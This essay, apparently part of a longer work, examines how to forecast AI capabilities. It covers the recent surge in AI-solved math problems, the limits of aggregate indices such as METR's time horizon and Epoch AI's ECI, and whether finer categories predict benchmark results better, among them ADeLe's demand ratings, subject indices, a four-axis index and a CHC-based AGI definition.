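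A forecast extrapolated from past solutions would have been far too low. There had been at most 31 solutions in 34 years, or less than one a year, so the natural forecast for six months was zero or one. At the record year's pace, it would have been two. The actual pace was 16 times that of the record year and about 70 times the earlier average. METR's time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months, grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, far less than the increase in the pace of solutions.

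A threshold is the most likely explanation. If many of these problems needed a similar level of ability, then models just short of it would have solved almost none, and slightly better ones could have solved dozens within months. The long record of slow progress reflected what human mathematicians could do, so it contained almost no information about models approaching that level.

Mathematics also avoids most of the bottlenecks that slow down software. A correct proof is a finished product that needs no customer, licence or manager's approval, and a computer can check it if somebody writes it in a suitable form. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to AI, both in training and in use.

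Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's success therefore did not come mainly from counterexamples, which are often hard to find but easy to check. It extended to long proofs, but these are also checkable, so it gives little reason to expect a similar jump in evaluation design or claims handling.

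### What a height on the line stands for

If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* makes an objection that applies to every aggregate. It accepts that a line that has been straight for years often stays straight for another year or two. But people usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a certain height, and extending the line doesn't show that. For example, forecasters could predict a language model's perplexity, but they had to run the model to find out what level of chess skill went with it. The page's main concern is the point at which AI becomes able to kill everyone, which nobody can mark on a graph in advance.

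The mathematical results support this objection. Even a forecaster who knew at the start of 2026 exactly how the ECI and the time horizon would develop couldn't have derived the number 32. The time horizon is especially hard to apply to open problems because it ranks tasks by how long people take to complete them, and nobody had completed these.

The objection is weaker for events that happen often. OpenAI can observe which tasks its agents complete today, compare that with their index scores, and use the relation to estimate what a slightly better model will do. This gives an index score a practical meaning, at least for one company and one type of task. The same relation may not hold for other companies or tasks, since agents' success rates at a single company ranged from 79% on one kind of work to 25% on another.

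The gap between test horizons and horizons in real work also changes over time. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If the gap had stayed at a factor of 33, a forecaster could have divided every future horizon by 33. Because it is growing, somebody has to keep measuring it, and an estimate for several years ahead is mostly guesswork.

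Forecasters have nothing yet to calibrate against for an event that has never happened, such as AI doing all of a company's research without people. The mathematical results suggest that it is risky to treat this uncertainty as a reason to expect such events late, as some people do. A forecaster who had waited for the number of solved problems to start rising would have had almost no notice.

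## Finer categories and whether they predict better

Since agents' success rates vary so much between kinds of work, even within one company, a forecaster might do better to track several abilities separately than to track capability as a whole. Researchers have tried dividing it by the demands of each task, by subject, by statistical axis and by the categories of human psychology. Any of these describes past results in more detail than one number does. To be worth forecasting with, a finer category should pass four tests:

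- It predicts results left out of the fit better than the aggregate does.
- It still does so for later generations of models.
- There is a known reason why the tasks or abilities in it go together.
- It has enough results behind it to estimate a level or a trend.

The tests conflict because a narrower category is more likely to have a single cause but contains fewer results.

### Rating each task by what it demands

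ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) is the most thoroughly tested candidate. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which rates every test question on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, which make it harder without requiring more skill. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

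The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following a written guide for each scale. Members of the team checked a sample of 900 ratings, and GPT-4o agreed well with their consensus (0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good).

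The team then gave the questions to 15 language models and built an ability profile for each. For each level of a scale, they kept only the questions at that level whose other demands were no higher, and calculated the share the model got right. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these success rates and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning therefore solves about half the questions at level 4 and more of the easier ones.

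A model's profile depends only on its own results, whereas an ECI score or a statistical factor also depends on which other models are in the sample. The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis misses any ability that all the models in a sample share or all lack, because it works from differences between models. If no current model could handle insurance claims with missing pages, for example, factor analysis would not reveal this as a separate ability.

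### One task worked through

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B is a small reasoning model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. A hard problem from OlymMATH, a set of olympiad questions, might demand 5, 4 and 4.

The supplement to the paper gives a simple formula for comparing the two profiles. Zhou and colleagues subtract each demand from the matching ability and convert the difference into a chance of success with the same logistic function that the ECI uses. They then combine the chances, for instance with a geometric mean. With only these three scales, that means multiplying the three chances and taking the cube root:

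| Scale | Ability | Demand, school problem | Chance | Demand, olympiad problem | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 92% | 5 | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 96% | 4 | 57% |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 | 99% | 4 | 55% |
| Combined | | | 96% | | 49% |

The model's actual scores were 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. The formula ranks the two benchmarks correctly but greatly overestimates performance on the olympiad problems, partly because a geometric mean lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Multiplying the chances without taking the root would give 12% for the olympiad problem. With all 18 scales, though, that rule would give almost every problem a low chance of success, since eighteen chances of 90% multiply to 15%.

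The example also shows that a subject label can convey little about how well a model will perform. Both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning, yet the same model solves nearly all of one and fails most of the other.

### How well the ratings predict

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a random forest for each model instead of using the formula. The forest uses the ratings of past questions, and whether the model got them right, to estimate the model's chance of success on a new question. They measure its accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that the forest gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

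The team tested the predictors on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks they had left out of training, and on whole benchmarks they had left out:

| Information about each question | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demands and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bloom's taxonomy (six levels of learning) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
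| Six types of use, such as summarising | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A language model fine-tuned on the questions' full text predicted as well as the 18 demand ratings on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and dropped further on unfamiliar benchmarks. The demand ratings probably carry over better because they leave out wording and other details specific to one benchmark.

Microsoft's blog post about the method, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't a percentage of correct predictions. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.85.

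The overall difficulty rating is the closest thing in the table to a general category. GPT-4o produced it by rating each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The 18 demands beat it by 0.11 on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but by only 0.05 on unfamiliar benchmarks, which most resemble the cases a forecaster cares about. Because the rating has only five possible values, it can't distinguish between questions at the same level, so a finer difficulty score might have closed some of the gap.

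Bloom's taxonomy and the types of use did worse than the single difficulty rating on every test. A question's difficulty seems to be more useful for prediction than the kind of task it is, and ADeLe may succeed largely because it records a difficulty level for every ability.

ADeLe predicts whether a model will succeed on individual questions, whereas people normally use a capability index to forecast its score on a whole benchmark. An average score predicts the same chance of success for every question in a benchmark, so its AUROC within that benchmark is 0.5 by definition. An insurer that wants to send only the easier claims to an AI model would need predictions for individual claims, and an average wouldn't help it choose them. But the team didn't compare ADeLe with an index's forecasts of whole-benchmark scores, so the results don't show that ADeLe would beat the ECI at making them.

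### Whether ADeLe holds for newer models

ADeLe's advantage is less clear for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o rating the demands. On unfamiliar benchmarks, this version had an AUROC of 0.80 for GPT-4o's answers, compared with 0.73 for the single difficulty rating. For the four strongest reasoning models in the study, both methods averaged 0.70.

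The team attributes this to the questions being too easy for such models. Few questions are at level 5 or above, and the best models still answer many of those correctly. If the team is right, harder questions could restore the advantage. The 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the study can't show how well the method works for the models of late 2026.

The most useful scales also differed between families of models. Logical reasoning was the second most informative rating for predicting the performance of Meta's Llama models but wasn't among the top ten for the DeepSeek reasoning models. A forecaster who had learned which demands matter for the Llama models would have had to relearn this for the DeepSeek models.

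ADeLe gives better evidence about causes. Abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, whereas training for reasoning improved quantitative and logical reasoning, even in small models. It also improved the ability to understand other minds, which surprised the team. Developers can increase size and reasoning training separately, so knowledge and reasoning may improve at different times. The models also differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would give.

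A profile of abilities can also help predict how models behave as agents. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) uses seven abilities measured by benchmarks to predict seven aspects of how a model carries out tasks, including how it chooses actions and recovers from errors. For all seven aspects, the predictions for model families left out of the fit were more accurate than guessing the average. A single general score would probably beat that guess too, so the result doesn't show that seven abilities predict better than one score. On banking tasks, adding the record of how models carried out their work made the predictions more accurate than using the abilities alone, so the record contained useful information that the benchmark scores didn't.

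### Epoch AI's indices for single subjects

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives models a separate score for each subject. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI and recalculates the models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in that subject. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse than that model on other tests.

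The clearest finding so far comes from Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which reports that Anthropic's Claude models score above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The strength in software has lasted through most generations. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general level in mathematics.

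If a forecaster in 2025 had adjusted each prediction for future Claude models by the usual gap in that subject, the software forecasts would probably have improved, but the mathematics forecasts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 would have been too low. Anthropic's focus on software agents may explain the strength in software, and a company can change its focus at any time.

These indices can't show which subject is improving faster, because Epoch AI rescales each one so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the general ECI. If ability in mathematics had grown twice as much as ability in software between those two models, both indices would still rise by 20 points. Similar trend lines therefore don't show that two subjects are progressing at the same pace. The indices can still reveal a sudden jump, or a company's models moving from below average to above average in a subject.

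The data behind the subject indexes are also thin. A model needs scores on only two benchmarks to get a subject index, compared with four for the general ECI. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general ECI included almost none on that subject. Anyone using the general ECI to forecast hacking ability would have been extrapolating almost entirely from other subjects.

Epoch AI presents the indices as describing models' strengths and doesn't report whether they predict held-out scores better than the general ECI does. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's results give some reason to doubt that they do, since removing every other benchmark in a test's subject made no clear difference to the pair's predictions.

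### Four axes with people on the same scale

A four-axis version of the ECI, fitted in August 2026, tries to solve a problem that arises when people and models share one scale. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can fit both. The new index treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional test-takers and estimates four abilities for every person or model:

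expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the *a*s describe how much the benchmark depends on each. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score that guessing would earn, such as 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If a benchmark depends equally on two abilities, a model with values of 2 and 0 has the same expected score as a model with 1 and 1. Many real jobs require several abilities at once. For example, excellent legal knowledge doesn't help someone who can't read the file. The index's developers tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge.

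They named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, very hard mathematics |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests, mostly saturated |

When the developers predicted each score from the others, four axes did far better than one, by about 1,000 points (with a margin of error of 33) on a measure of predictive fit. But the comparison included the human groups and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis was bound to get wrong. It therefore doesn't show how much the extra axes help predict one model's score from other models' scores.

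The main weakness is a shortage of data. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the method must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of axes. The developers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a family will probably improve on the last. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the second partly builds in the upward trend that a forecaster would want the data to establish.

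Even then, the ten runs placed the human groups in two different ways that fit the scores equally well. Six runs put the best models above the average person in fluid intelligence and had them reaching expert level by spring 2027. The other four still put the models below the average person. Some forecast dates differ by years between the two solutions, and the existing scores aren't enough to tell which is right.

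The eight benchmarks that most purely define the legacy axis have had no new results since mid-2024, so the axis may reflect the period in which researchers used them. That would make it more like "grue", a category defined partly by date, than like an ability. The developers sensibly left it out of their forecasts.

### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its categories on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities group together, which psychologists built from a century of test results. The definition covers ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, and combines them into a percentage that measures how close an AI system comes to a well-educated adult.

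One advantage of these categories is that psychologists settled on them long before language models existed, so nobody could have picked them to favor a particular model or trend. Another is that they cover abilities, such as long-term memory, that few popular benchmarks test.

The objection is that people's abilities may group together for reasons that don't apply to machines. Adults have similar brains, and the pattern of their abilities is stable from one generation to the next. The ADeLe Team points out that the population of AI models changes every few months. In the 2025 preprint of the ADeLe paper, Zhou and colleagues add that some human categories, such as reasoning and comprehension, still make sense for machines, while working memory and processing speed reveal little about them. For example, a person's processing speed is fairly stable, but a company can make a model answer faster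 by running it on better chips.

This objection matters more for prediction than for the definition. Human categories suit the task of measuring how close AI is to matching an educated adult, because that requires comparing it with what adults can do. Using those categories to predict the next model's scores needs separate evidence. The overall percentage, like any average, also doesn't show which domains a system is weak in.

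The ADeLe Team says that such lists can't predict well because they don't place tasks and models on common scales of difficulty. The team developed a rival method, so it has an interest in this claim, but the poor results of Bloom's taxonomy give the claim some support. The team concedes that the initial choice of categories matters little if researchers then test which ones predict. Its own scales borrow heavily from human psychology.

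### The case against splitting

Dividing a fixed set of results evenly among 18 categories multiplies the random error in each category's average by about 4.2, the square root of 18. ADeLe's predictions avoid much of this increase because every question is rated on every scale and so contributes to all of them. Its ability profiles are more prone to random error because, for each ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. That leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions for knowledge of natural sciences, but only about 290 for verbal expression.

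Finer categories also give researchers more freedom to find a pattern that isn't there. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten benchmarks into groups. Suppose a researcher tries 20 groupings that predict no better than the aggregate, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to beat it by luck. The chance that at least one will seem to beat it is 64%.

A mild version of this problem occurs in the ADeLe study. With only the six most informative ratings, the AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.74, almost as high as with the full set. That suggests most of the finer distinctions add little to prediction. But Zhou and colleagues picked the six after training on all the benchmarks, including those they later treated as unfamiliar, so the result probably overstates how well a forecaster would do with six scales chosen in advance.

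Splitting capability into finer categories doesn't avoid Goodman's riddle either. Someone who replaces "capability" with "mathematics" still has to ask whether school arithmetic is evidence about olympiad problems, and replacing "mathematics" with "quantitative reasoning" means asking whether short problems are evidence about long ones. Any category might group two different kinds of thing, as "jade" groups two minerals, and all the evidence might come from only one of them.

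In practice, though, we can tell when to stop dividing categories. Kim argued that a division matters only if the parts differ in a way that affects the inference, and we can test this by predicting held-out results. When Zhou and colleagues added the most informative scales one at a time, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks stopped improving after about eight, even though the remaining scales differed in meaning from those already added. Evidence from more benchmarks might justify more categories later.

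### Where a split has beaten the aggregate

Finer categories have worked best for predicting results on one test from results on others. ADeLe's 18 demands are clearly better than a single difficulty rating at predicting which questions a model will get right, at least for the models of 2024. The gain is much smaller for a benchmark's total score, where Zhu found that several factors predicted only slightly better than a plain average.

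Epoch AI's split between reasoning models and earlier ones has been the most successful so far for projecting trends over time. It has a known cause, a change in training, but forecasters could make the split only in hindsight. No split by ability has a comparable record. ADeLe has no trend over time to extend, Epoch AI's subject indices obscure differences in pace, and the first dates forecast by the four-axis index have not yet arrived.

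Finer categories could help most in projecting how models will perform in actual use, but the evidence for them is weakest there. The distinction between tasks that a program can check and tasks that call for judgment fits what METR has observed, but nobody has shown that it predicts success in a particular workplace better than an index does. A fair trial would set the categories now, have several firms score models on their own work in 2027, and compare how well the categories and the ECI predicted those scores. Some of the firms would have to do work that looks nothing like a benchmark, because a trial limited to software companies would leave out the cases where the two forecasts are most likely to disagree.
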